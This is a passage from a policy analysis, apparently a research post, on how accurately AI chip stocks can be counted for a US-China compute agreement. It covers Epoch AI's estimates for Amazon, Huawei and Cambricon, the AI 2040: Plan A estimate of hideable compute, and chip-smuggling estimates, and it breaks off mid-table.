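Epoch AI has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon. The company designs its Trainium chips through a subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, and does not publish their quarterly revenue. It uses outside design partners, but they earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom earns from the TPU. Because there is so little revenue data, You and colleagues started their estimate from buildings.

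In January 2026 they looked at two large data centre sites that Amazon had built for Anthropic, one in New Carlisle, Indiana, and one in Mississippi. From satellite images and Amazon's statements, they estimated that the sites held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, a million of them in New Carlisle. They judged that these were about half of all Trainium2s in use, which gave their estimate of 2.5 million. They considered anything from 2 to 3 million plausible.

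A few weeks later, Amazon gave a figure of 1.4 million, 30% below the bottom of that range. The range was not labelled a 90% interval, so the miss does not strictly show that a 90% interval failed. Epoch AI's *Changelog* does not settle this either, because it lists only the cut from about 2.5 million to about 1.4 million, made on 23 March, and gives no interval for either number. But anyone who had used the published range to judge Amazon's stock would have ruled out the true number.

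Both steps of the estimate contributed to the error. Epoch AI now puts the two sites at about 1.03 million chips at the end of 2025, with roughly 714,000 in New Carlisle. The earlier figure of a million for New Carlisle matched Amazon's plan for the end of the year, which Amazon seems to have missed. Correcting this alone would have lowered the total from 2.5 million to about 2 million. The remaining 600,000 came from the guess that the two sites held half of all the chips, when they held about 74% (1.03 million of 1.4 million).

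Some of the evidence available in January had suggested a larger share. Amazon had reported that revenue from renting out Trainium2s grew 150% in the quarter after the Indiana site opened, which means that three-fifths of that quarter's revenue was new. SemiAnalysis had also described Anthropic as the only large outside user of the chips, with needs well above Amazon's own. But the research firm Omdia had estimated that Amazon installed 1.3 million chips of its own design in 2024, before most of the capacity at the two sites existed. Although Omdia did not separate Trainium2s from older and much weaker models, its estimate made a large fleet elsewhere seem plausible.

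Early in 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to predict that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2s made that year. You and colleagues also had this prediction but thought that it by then looked like an underestimate. It turned out to be much better than their own estimate. After Amazon's disclosure, Epoch AI put 2025 deliveries at about 1.1 million.

Epoch AI has since built a new model from the evidence about the sites, with better guesses about their share. It gives a median of 1.9 million and a 90% interval from 1.3 to 2.7 million. The interval now barely includes the actual figure of 1.4 million, and the median is still 36% too high, even though Epoch AI already knew that figure when it published the model.

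For an agreement, the direction of the mistake matters as much as its size. Suppose a treaty had begun in January 2026 and the United States had truthfully declared 1.4 million Trainium2s. Chinese inspectors who relied on the published range would have concluded that at least 600,000 chips, or about 400,000 H100e, were missing. They could have cited a respectable American source for this false accusation.

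Amazon's disclosure removed most, but not all, of the uncertainty. The company gave only a lower bound, "over 1.4 million", and said the chips had "landed", which could mean either that they had arrived or that they were running. The number also seems to describe early February, not the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests allowing about 10% for these ambiguities. Amazon has separately said that Anthropic's Claude models run on more than a million Trainium2s, which is consistent with the revised estimate.

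The number of Amazon's other chips remains poorly known. For 2024, Epoch AI gives a range of 200,000 to 1 million older Trainium and Inferentia chips, each about 30% as powerful as a Trainium2. Even a million of them would make up only about a fifth of the computing capacity of Amazon's own chips. Epoch AI's model leaves out the Trainium3, which reached customers in December 2025. Morgan Stanley had forecast that TSMC would make about 180,000 of them that year.

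### Huawei's disputed total and Cambricon's published one

Huawei is not publicly traded and does not publish its chip sales, so Epoch AI relies on other analysts' estimates. Most of the estimates for 2024 are close. SemiAnalysis and the brokerage Bernstein both put production of the Ascend 910B at 450,000, and the Chinese outlet 36Kr reported about 400,000, but the Financial Times reported only 200,000.

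The estimates for 2025 are much further apart. SemiAnalysis expected about 805,000 Ascends, most of them the newer and more powerful 910C. Bernstein expected 700,000, half of them 910Bs and half 910Cs. Bloomberg gave a figure only for the 910C, and the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 for all Ascends. The last column of the table converts each estimate into H100e at the rates that Epoch AI's totals imply, about 0.35 for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

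| Estimate for 2025 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total chips | H100e (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 555,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | no figure | 300,000 | no figure | 230,000 (910C only) |
| US Commerce Department | no split | no split | 200,000 | 70,000–155,000 |

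Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips that China made entirely within its own supply chain. Huawei used processor dies from TSMC and imported high-bandwidth memory until the United States tightened its export rules. If the department excluded chips with foreign parts, its figure and SemiAnalysis's could both be right, and those chips would account for the other 600,000. An agreement would have to include them too, because they run AI models just as well.

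Epoch AI prefers SemiAnalysis's figure because SemiAnalysis specialises in semiconductors and gives much more detail. That choice is sensible, but the resulting interval, 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, is narrower than the range of the sources' estimates. Bernstein's figures imply about 390,000 H100e, which is below the interval, even though its chip total is only 13% lower than SemiAnalysis's. Most of the gap in H100e comes from differences in the mix of chip models.

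A negotiator could exploit this disagreement without falsifying any evidence. China could have declared 200,000 Ascend chips for 2025 and cited the US government, or declared 700,000 or 800,000 and cited Bernstein or SemiAnalysis. No one could have disproved any of these declarations from published estimates alone.

Huawei's chips are also hard to convert into H100e. Published ratings for the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, depending on the version. Huawei has published no 8-bit rating for the 910C, so Epoch AI assumes it is twice the 16-bit rating.

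Cambricon makes a useful comparison because it sells to the same Chinese market but has been listed in Shanghai since 2020. According to its 2025 annual report, it made 127,673 chips that year and sold 117,436. An analyst only has to subtract the small, cheap chips for embedded devices. Epoch AI divides the 2025 revenue from these, 3.39 million yuan, by an estimated price of 471 yuan and gets about 7,200 chips. That leaves sales of about 110,200 for the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main AI chip.

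The weakest number here is the price of 471 yuan, which comes from the 2024 accounts. The growth rates in the report imply that Cambricon made about 25,000 chips in 2024 and sold about 38,900. Epoch AI assumes that the 25,000 were all Siyuan 590s and that the other 13,900 sold were embedded chips, although the production figure covers all of Cambricon's products. Outside estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s support this assumption. Purchases by Cambricon's largest customer, widely thought to be TikTok's owner, ByteDance, also support it. That customer supplied 79% of Cambricon's revenue, and press reports put ByteDance's purchases at about 20,000 chips, or 80% of the estimated 25,000.

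If the embedded chips cost half as much as Epoch AI assumes, the count of Siyuan 590s for 2025 would fall by only 6% or 7%. Analysts have to guess Nvidia's prices to estimate its units, but they can use Cambricon's units to calculate its average price, which was about $8,500 in 2025.

Even so, a good count of chips can still give a poor estimate of capacity. Epoch AI rates the Siyuan 590 at 0.26 H100e based on an article that puts its 8-bit speed at 512 trillion operations per second. Other reports put its 16-bit speed at 345 trillion. If the chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, as Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's 910C, its rating would be about 0.35 H100e. Cambricon's sales in 2025 would then come to 39,000 H100e instead of 29,000. These amounts are small, but Cambricon will matter more if it meets its reported target of 500,000 chips in 2026.

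### Chips that the database leaves out

The omitted designers publish so little that analysts have even less to work with than they do for Huawei. Epoch AI thinks these designers probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, but it describes its research on most of them as limited and shallow. What is known suggests that 10% overstates their share.

Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper. If it had, they would have made up about 1% of the world's stock at the end of the year. It probably fell well short, since it had missed a target of only $500 million in sales the year before and wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in mid-2025. Meta said in March 2026 that it had installed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, but most were probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's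 power. Groq, a start-up that makes chips for running models quickly, told investors to expect $500 million in revenue in 2025, less than 1% of what Nvidia earned from data centres that year. Microsoft has installed some of its own Maia chips but has said little about how many.

Sceptics have a stronger argument about future counts than about present ones. An in-house chip can go from negligible to important within two years, as Trainium2 did, and a company that installs chips in its own buildings does not have to report any sales. If an agreement covered only the six designers in the database, a state would have a reason to favour a seventh designer.

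For gaming cards, the number sold matters less than what their owners could do with them. Nvidia has earned close to 90% of its revenue from data centres in recent years, and gaming cards are only part of the rest, which also includes professional graphics cards and chips for cars and robots. But revenue is a poor guide to gaming cards' computing capacity, because they are much cheaper than data-centre chips. They are best suited to small-scale AI work, so an agreement that covered only very large training runs could probably ignore most of them, but one that also limited the running of small models could not.

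Epoch AI's figures leave out some older chips because the data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for most other designers. The figures also still include retired chips, which creates a small error in the opposite direction. The harder problem for an inspector is that sales records don't show whether an owner scrapped a chip or failed to declare it.

### How the measure of performance changes the total

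Governments might agree on the number of chips of every type and still disagree about total capacity. The choice of number format matters little, because most chips that can handle numbers half as long do about twice as many operations per second on them. American export rules measure total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. Bernstein figures quoted by Epoch AI give Huawei's 910B 2.2 times the total processing performance of Nvidia's H20, and the Siyuan 590 1.9 times. Measured in H100e, the ratios are about 2.3 and 1.7.

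Results change much more when the measure includes more than arithmetic. Producing text requires repeatedly moving large amounts of data from memory to the processor and, for a large model, between chips, so a processor with a high rating can spend much of its time waiting for data. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces the index of agent performance to account for this.

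Li reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times, which implies quite different weights for old and new chips. If both rates describe the whole stock, chips more than a year old make up about 38% of its 8-bit capacity (1 ÷ 2.6) but only 22% of its capacity to run agents (1 ÷ 4.6). Suppose a state hid 1 million H100e out of a world stock of 40 million, or 2.5%. The hidden chips would represent about 1.4% of the world's capacity to run agents if they were typical of chips more than a year old, and about 3.2% if they were typical of the past year's chips.

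Switching to the other measure could therefore make a violation look more than 40% smaller, or about a quarter larger, even if everyone agreed on how many chips were missing. Governments would also have an interest in the choice, because Li's index would make a country with many older chips look less powerful and a country with the newest ones look more powerful. The index does not settle which measure is right for an agreement, because Li designed it for running models, and training them might matter more for a treaty.

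Sceptics can fairly say that a single capacity figure for a country hides a political choice about how to measure capacity. This objection to counting is weaker than it first appears, because inspectors could record chips by type and quantity, and the parties could then apply whatever measure they had agreed on. The parties could later change the measure without repeating the inspections.

### Epoch AI's reply

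Epoch AI accepts that its estimates are rough. Most of its 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to about 1.5 times that estimate. It says it covers the largest designers in the most detail, so the least reliable figures tend to be the least important. Nvidia, for which the evidence is best, makes up most of the total.

For the world total, the errors described above mostly support this defence. The Trainium2 mistake was one of the worst in the database relative to the number it concerned, but it changed the world total by only 3% to 4%. If the Commerce Department were right about every Ascend made in 2025, the estimated world stock at the end of that year would fall by only about 2%. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia, so an error would have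 to be very large relative to Huawei's output to change the world total noticeably.

Google is now too large for the same argument to work. According to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in its third quarter of 2026. That is about a quarter of the 7.9 million that the sales trend implies the world added in a similar period. If the estimate is as uncertain as most in the database, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 million. That range is 1.7 million H100e wide, more than twice the capacity of all the Ascends that Epoch AI thinks Huawei made in 2024 and 2025.

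A small error in the world total can also be a large error for one country. Using the Commerce Department's figure for 2025 would lower the estimate of China's stock by about 400,000 H100e. If China held about a tenth of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of that year, the reduction would be a fifth of its stock. China would have a similar problem estimating the American stock, because Google and Amazon hold most of their own chips inside the United States.

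The doubters have shown that published estimates cannot support an agreement by themselves. It is harder to show that inspectors with access to company records would do as badly. Broadcom knows how many TPUs it has shipped, and Amazon corrected an error of 1.1 million chips in one sentence. TSMC makes both companies' chips in Taiwan, so inspectors could compare the American records with those of a manufacturer in another jurisdiction. But for chips that China makes at home, the government whose declaration the inspectors would be checking has authority over the designer, the factory and most of the buyers.

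## The case that a state could hide only about one percent of the world's compute

Company records would settle most of the disputes among outside analysts about how many chips each designer has sold. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to estimate how much compute a state could still hide from a government that could use such records. It is a policy recommendation written as a year-by-year story, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and so delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. The two governments don't trust each other, so each needs to be able to tell whether the other has hidden chips.

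In the plan's supplement on covert AI projects, the team imagines a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. It assumes that China runs the effort competently and that the United States competently carries out the plan's policies. The team is 80% confident that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power by the start of the deal without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. This is close to an estimate of China's hidden margin, but the effort would count as undetected even if American officials had good grounds for suspicion, such as a buyer who could not explain where some chips went.

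### The estimate in chips

In the team's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 of them. The world's stock would have to double every year to reach that level from roughly 40 million in September 2026, somewhat slower than its recent growth. The table converts the team's figures into H100e for the scenario and for a deal that began at today's stock.

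| Figure | Share of world stock | H100e out of 200 million | H100e out of 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the 80% interval | 0.1% | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| Hidden stock in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Median, according to a co-author | 0.5% | 1 million | 200,000 |
| Median, as a reader quotes the supplement | 0.75% | 1.5 million | 300,000 |
| Top of the 80% interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million | 560,000 |

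*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives the co-author's median as roughly 0.5%. The figure of 1.5 million H100e is also supposed to be the median. The two would agree if the world had 300 million H100e when the deal began, a total it would reach about seven months into 2029 at the scenario's rate of growth. By either figure, the covert project in the story has only a third to a half as many chips as the team's median. The 1.5 million also doesn't account for the chance that the United States finds the project after the deal has begun.

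The top of the interval is 14 times its bottom, whereas the 90% intervals for chip sales usually span a factor of about two. If the team's uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, a 90% interval would run from about 0.07% to 2%, and 2% would be 4 million H100e in the scenario. The team is fairly confident that the hidden stock would be a small share of the world's compute, but much less sure how small that share would be.

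The percentages refer to specialised AI hardware. A state could in theory do AI work on ordinary phones and computers, but the team does not think it could do so secretly on a scale that matters. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model (a model as capable as the best available) would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. The largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and those machines had AI chips.

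### What inspectors would know

The team expects inspectors to find nearly all existing chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, gives the reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The few companies that design AI chips and the few factories that make them are all in the United States, China or places that one of the two can strongly influence. Most chips already sold are in data centres too big to hide. Inspectors could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips.

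Alexander may be relying too much on the size of the buildings. The very large sites that Liang describes account for only about 27% of the world's deployed computing power. Many smaller data centres are also conspicuous, so Alexander could still be right that most chips are hard to hide. But the customer records would have to account for a large share of the world's chips, not just a small remainder.

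Those records would be much better evidence than anything outside analysts have. An inspector with Nvidia's order books could start from a list of chips with the serial number, buyer and delivery date of each. The buyer would have to produce the chip, show who bought it next, or show that it had been destroyed. TSMC's production records would show whether Nvidia had left any chips off the list. Inspectors could visit data centres to check the serial numbers on the racks against the paperwork, and informants could report chips missing from the paperwork.

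Inspectors would have a list of the chips that nobody could account for, and they could question each chip's last known owner. They would no longer need to guess at prices or profit margins.

Some of those chips would be missing for innocent reasons. Companies go bankrupt, resellers keep poor records, and owners scrap hardware without telling the manufacturer. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would make up a tenth of the scenario's stock in 2029, and many of those chips would by then be near the end of their working lives. If the owners of just 5% of them had no record of what happened to them, 1 million H100e would be missing without any cheating, as much as the co-author's median for a deliberate Chinese effort.

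A hidden margin of 1% is plausible only if honest owners can account for about 99% of their chips, or if inspectors can distinguish carelessness from cheating. Inspectors would have some chance of doing so, because carelessly lost chips should be scattered across many owners and countries, whereas a large diversion would leave many chips missing from a few related buyers. A government that expected an agreement could also require proof of destruction for retired chips now, since nobody can honestly create such records later.

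### Gathering chips into monitored sites

Once the two governments had found nearly all the chips, they would move them to licensed data centres, which the plan calls "whitesites". Each side's auditors could inspect the other side's whitesites, and auditors at the chip factories would make sure that new chips went to the same sites. Alexander says that equipment to monitor how the chips are used would take one to two years to prepare.

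The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a much stricter halt to AI development, has drafted an agreement that also depends on tracking chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the total computation in a training run and enforce the limit by tracking AI chips and verifying their use. The draft has an article on consolidating chips and an appendix on ways to locate existing ones. It also describes how governments could introduce the agreement in stages, which would help with counting because they could begin keeping records before the strictest limits applied.

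Consolidating AI chips at licensed sites makes violations easier to prove, because any large group of chips found elsewhere is a violation, whoever owns it. Without consolidation, inspectors who find a few thousand chips in a warehouse have to work out whether the owner declared them. Consolidation also leaves inspectors with fewer places to visit regularly and gives owners less reason to resell chips privately.

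Inspectors could check a chip's approximate location without visiting it. A chip can hold a secret digital key and use it to sign replies to a trusted server, and the time each reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. This works only as long as nobody has extracted the key. A chip that was already missing when the system began would never reply, so this safeguard is more useful for tracking declared chips than for finding undeclared ones.

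### Whose 98.5 percent?

The team's estimate does not support Alexander's conclusion that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in monitored sites. The interval in the supplement is a share of the *world's* computing power, and China has only about a tenth of that power.

If China still had a tenth of the world's stock in 2029, it would have 20 million H100e. If it hid 2.8 million, the top of the interval, that would be 14% of its chips, and inspectors would have found the other 86%. If it hid 1 million, the co-author's median, that would be 5%, and inspectors would have found 95%. If inspectors found 98.5%, the hidden stock would be 300,000 H100e, or 0.15% of the world's, which is close to the bottom of the interval.

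A diversion effort might also take chips that would otherwise have gone to other countries. China's real stock would then be more than 20 million chips, and the hidden share would be slightly lower but still far above 1.5%.

The same number of hidden chips would be a much smaller share of the American total. If the United States had 72% of the world's computing power, as Epoch AI estimates for chips sold since 2022, it could hide 1% of the world's stock by not declaring just 1.4% of its own. To rule out hiding on that scale, Chinese inspectors would have to account for almost 99% of American chips, while American inspectors would have to account for only 90% of Chinese chips. But most American chips belong to listed companies that publish accounts and whose employees can talk to journalists.

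*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests that a covert American project could probably obtain about as much compute as a Chinese one, but the team has analysed that case less closely. This is a significant gap, since China would presumably want to know how much the United States could hide before signing a treaty. The world total would also have to include both projects, so if each government hid 0.5%, inspectors would be looking for 1%.

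### Competent enforcement and a year's notice

The low estimate depends on the United States enforcing the plan well. Alexander acknowledges that in the story the United States makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they naturally would, including by trying to thwart it. Richard Ngo, who helped the team improve the plan, called it an optimistic forecast. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* reports his complaint that readers cannot easily tell which parts are goals and which parts the authors included for realism. The team has since pointed readers to a supplement that separates the two.

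The authors give Plan A or something like it a 5% to 20% chance of being adopted, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with them. A government that adopted it might still enforce the rules badly, in which case the interval of 0.1% to 1.4% would not apply. If a less competent government let through three times as many chips, the median would rise from 0.5% to 1.5% of the world's stock, just above that interval.

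Past enforcement has fallen short of what the plan requires. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, more than 3% of the world's stock at the time. Those chips would make up 1.7% of today's stock, so if a deal began now and China declared none of them, they alone would exceed the top of the team's interval. By 2029 they would make up only a third of one percent of the scenario's stock, and many would have worn out.

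The rapid growth of the stock also limits what China could gain by starting earlier. If the stock doubles every year, half of the 200 million H100e in the scenario would have shipped in the year before the deal, and China would need to divert about 1% of those to obtain 1 million. If it started three years before the deal instead of one, it could draw on 175 million H100e of shipments instead of 100 million. Diverting the same fraction of shipments for three times as long would therefore yield only 75% more.

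That calculation understates the advantage of an early start if enforcement is lax at first, because the state could then obtain a larger fraction of the early chips. It also no longer holds if chip production levels off. Each additional year would then add as much as the last, and a patient state could gain far more.

These assumptions are largely matters of judgement. Nobody has tried a diversion under Plan A's rules, so the team has no success rate to measure. Its members say that many of them had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, that they remain substantially uncertain, and that further work could greatly improve the analysis. The 80% interval therefore summarises informed opinion. An interval for Nvidia's sales also contains guesses, but those could eventually be checked against figures Nvidia publishes.

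### Whether inspectors can trust the first list

For chips that China makes at home, inspectors would have to rely on records under the Chinese government's authority. American auditors could examine the books of Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, but they would arrive after the two companies had made many chips. If the books were wrong from the beginning, the auditors could check them carefully and still confirm a wrong total.

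Alexander answers that the agreement must be "trustless", meaning each side would be safe even if the other cheated as hard as it could. This is realistic for most chips because China does not control the evidence. A false Chinese declaration of its Nvidia chips would have to match the records of their American designer and Taiwanese manufacturer. The Taiwanese records would be a less independent check on an American declaration, because Taiwan depends on American support.

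The main reason not to worry about hidden Chinese-made chips is that relatively few exist. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to produce one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia, which would be roughly 2.7% of world production. If Huawei's chips made up the same share of all existing computing power, it would have to leave about a fifth of them off its books to hide 0.5% of the world's total, and about half to hide 1.4%.

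A state could plausibly hide a fifth from people who have never seen the factory. Public estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 alone differ by about 2% of the world's stock at the time, which is more than the top of the team's interval. The low estimate therefore makes sense only if inspectors get real access to Chinese factories and can check what they are told there. If Huawei grows faster than Nvidia, this weakness will matter more each year.

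Some critics of the plan consider these worries excessive. They argue that governments willing to sign such a deal would be too afraid of AI to cheat, and that spies would probably discover a covert project anyway. They add that most of the project's chips would fail after about five years and would be hard to replace. Others reply that governments afraid of AI would still be tempted to cheat, because each would gain power by going slightly past the agreed limit while the other obeyed it.

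### After the deal begins

A state would have to keep its chips hidden for years, which the team expects to be difficult. In a discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, someone who appears to be a team member gives a covert project around a 10% chance of reaching "top-expert" AI (AI that outperforms the best human experts) undetected before 2040. In the scenario, better lie detectors and new ways to monitor AI systems leave both governments very confident by 2040 that no such project exists.

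*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a higher risk, around 20% in the first ten years, that a covert project would overtake the deal or come close enough to force the other side to respond. The two estimates are compatible because they describe different events. Both are high for a hidden stock that is probably less than 1% of the world's computing power, and both depend on what such a project could do with its chips as well as on how many it had.

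Under Plan A, the two governments would also keep building data centres. The co-author points out that as the total number of chips grows, inspectors must account for a larger percentage of them to rule out the same number of hidden chips. The table shows the percentages for two sizes of hidden stock.

| World stock | To rule out 500,000 H100e | To rule out 1.5 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 98.75% | 96.25% |
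| 200 million | 99.75% | 99.25% |
| 1 billion | 99.95% | 99.85% |

A fixed target such as 98.5% would therefore become less useful over time. With a stock of 1 billion H100e, the missing 1.5% would be 15 million, more than the combined total at all of Liang's very large sites in July 2026. Inspectors could probably do better than 98.5% with new chips, because they would track each one from the factory. But they would have to lose track of fewer than one in a thousand chips to keep the hidden stock below 1 million H100e.

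The same percentages apply to chips that inspectors have already found. If inspectors could not tell what 1% of the declared chips were doing, a government could secretly use 2 million of the scenario's 200 million H100e without hiding any hardware. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises the related concern that as companies and countries build up computing power under the deal, more of them could secretly start a very rapid improvement of AI by AI. A project that misused declared chips could have far more of them than one that relied on a hidden stock, but it would have to deceive auditors who were already in the building.

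## How many chips reach a country outside the official record

Plan A expects inspectors to follow nearly every chip from its maker to its present owner. Governments have not managed this so far. The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, but Chinese companies kept buying the chips from smugglers. Analysts' estimates of how many they got are rough, but most of the evidence suggests that the smuggled chips provide around 3% of the world's AI computing power.

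The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI, is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly what the American AI company xAI had at that date, and about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Legal imports and domestic production had given China about another 1.2 million H100e, so the smuggled share could be anything from a fifth of China's total to more than half.

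These figures cover only chips that physically entered China. Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres abroad, which American rules generally permit. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, objects to Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Rented chips are a smaller problem for a treaty count, because the host country would have to declare them.

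Epoch AI makes two estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China, one based on chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and the other on chips reaching buyers there.

### From known cases to a total

On the supply side, Epoch AI lists the diversions that prosecutors and journalists alleged in 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. The dozen cases add up to about 157,000 chips, equivalent in computing power to about 282,000 H100s. Two of the cases account for nearly 90% of that computing power.

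In the larger case, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100e. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China, but other passages suggest that prosecutors believe at least half did. Epoch AI puts the share between half and all.

The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would amount to 111,000 H100e. Epoch AI allows for anywhere from none to all of them having gone to China. Inspectors checking a declaration would also subtract the chips catalogued from the chips imported. For this one importer, the unexplained difference was more than 0.5% of the world's AI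 computing power at the time, even though Nvidia had already listed its servers.

To get from the known cases to a total, Epoch AI has to guess how much smuggling has come to light:

total smuggled = alleged diversion that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Nobody has measured the detection rate. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, influenced by research on tax evasion (25% detected) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender once can often uncover earlier sales.

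The table shows how much the estimate depends on that guess. The middle column counts all 282,000 alleged H100e. The right-hand column counts three-quarters of the Supermicro servers and half of the missing Megaspeed chips, then cuts the sum by a fifth because Epoch AI assumes reports of smuggling are typically about 80% accurate. That leaves about 153,000 H100e to scale up.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total if every allegation is true | Total after discounting the allegations |
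|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The right-hand column simplifies Epoch AI's method, which draws each of these inputs at random, but it comes close to the published result. Epoch AI's estimate from diversion only has a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone would produce an interval about that wide. More indictments would improve the count of known cases but would not show how many remain unknown.

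Epoch AI's report gives two 90% intervals for the detection rate, 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note, with almost the same median. The published lower bound of 180,000 is close to the table's figure for 80%, but the model's other uncertainties could also have lowered it from the figure for 60%, so the results don't show which upper limit the model used. The discrepancy affects how small the smuggling could plausibly be, but hardly changes the median.

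A more serious weakness is that the estimate depends on which cases have become public. If prosecutors had never brought the Supermicro case, the alleged total would have been 141,000 H100e, exactly half as much, and applying a 25% detection rate would have given half the estimate. An analyst should then have assumed a lower detection rate, but would have had no way of knowing that. Recent smuggling is also less likely to have come to light than older smuggling. In the Supermicro case, the public indictment came long after the Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the suspected buyer.

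### Counting the sellers in China

For the estimate at the other end of the trade, Epoch AI multiplied the number of people selling banned chips in China by the number of chips each sells. The method comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist found a similar number when they searched Chinese websites. They reasoned that the true number could be half or double that, since some sellers might be frauds or run several shops, and others might not advertise. They estimated that there were 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year.

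The midpoints of the two ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, or 118,000 chips a year in total. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such intermediaries, which would raise the total to about 144,000. Multiplying the low ends of the two ranges gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Most of the spread comes from the number of chips per seller. Press reports suggested an average of about 200 a year, but they also described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800.

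The result also depends on how the simulation treats differences between sellers. If one random draw sets the average volume for the whole market, a high draw raises every seller's sales at once and the interval becomes very wide. If each seller gets a separate draw, high and low draws cancel out and the interval becomes too narrow. Epoch AI compromised by having sellers' volumes vary partly together and partly individually. This is sensible, though no sales data exist to confirm it.

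Epoch AI had less evidence for 2025, so it widened the range to between 20 and 200 sellers. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when the United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of AI chips in China in those months, almost $400 million of it through a single company. Epoch AI's seller-based estimate totals 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

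### What averaging does to the interval

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by drawing a total from each and averaging them, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments give specific quantities. The top of the interval is nine or ten times the bottom for either estimate alone, and 5.5 times the bottom after averaging.

The interval narrows because extreme values rarely coincide. If one draw is 200,000 and the other is 1.2 million, their simple average is 700,000, close to the combined median of 660,000. The average falls below 290,000 only when both draws are low, or when one is very low and the other is modest. Averaging also raises the median, because both distributions have long upper tails and one very large draw pulls the average up. The combined median is therefore above the midpoint of the two separate medians (615,000), even though the lower estimate has more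 weight.

This narrowing is justified only to the extent that the two estimates' errors are independent, and the estimates share some evidence. Both use five of the listed cases, and the servers that the Financial Times found on sale in China may include some of those in the Supermicro indictment. Averaging also helps less if one of the methods is simply wrong. If Epoch AI had instead drawn each result at random from one estimate or the other, the interval would have run from roughly 190,000 to 1.9 million. Treaty negotiators would be wiser to use this wider range, because nobody knows which method is better.

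### Three estimates that share their evidence

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended their figure to 2025 and estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100e, with an interval from 194,000 to 1.3 million. The table gives the medians from Epoch AI's comparison. The earlier estimate for 2024 is Grunewald and Fist's, and the estimate for 2025 is ChinaTalk's.

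| Period | Earlier estimates: chips | Earlier estimates: H100e | Epoch AI: chips | Epoch AI: H100e |
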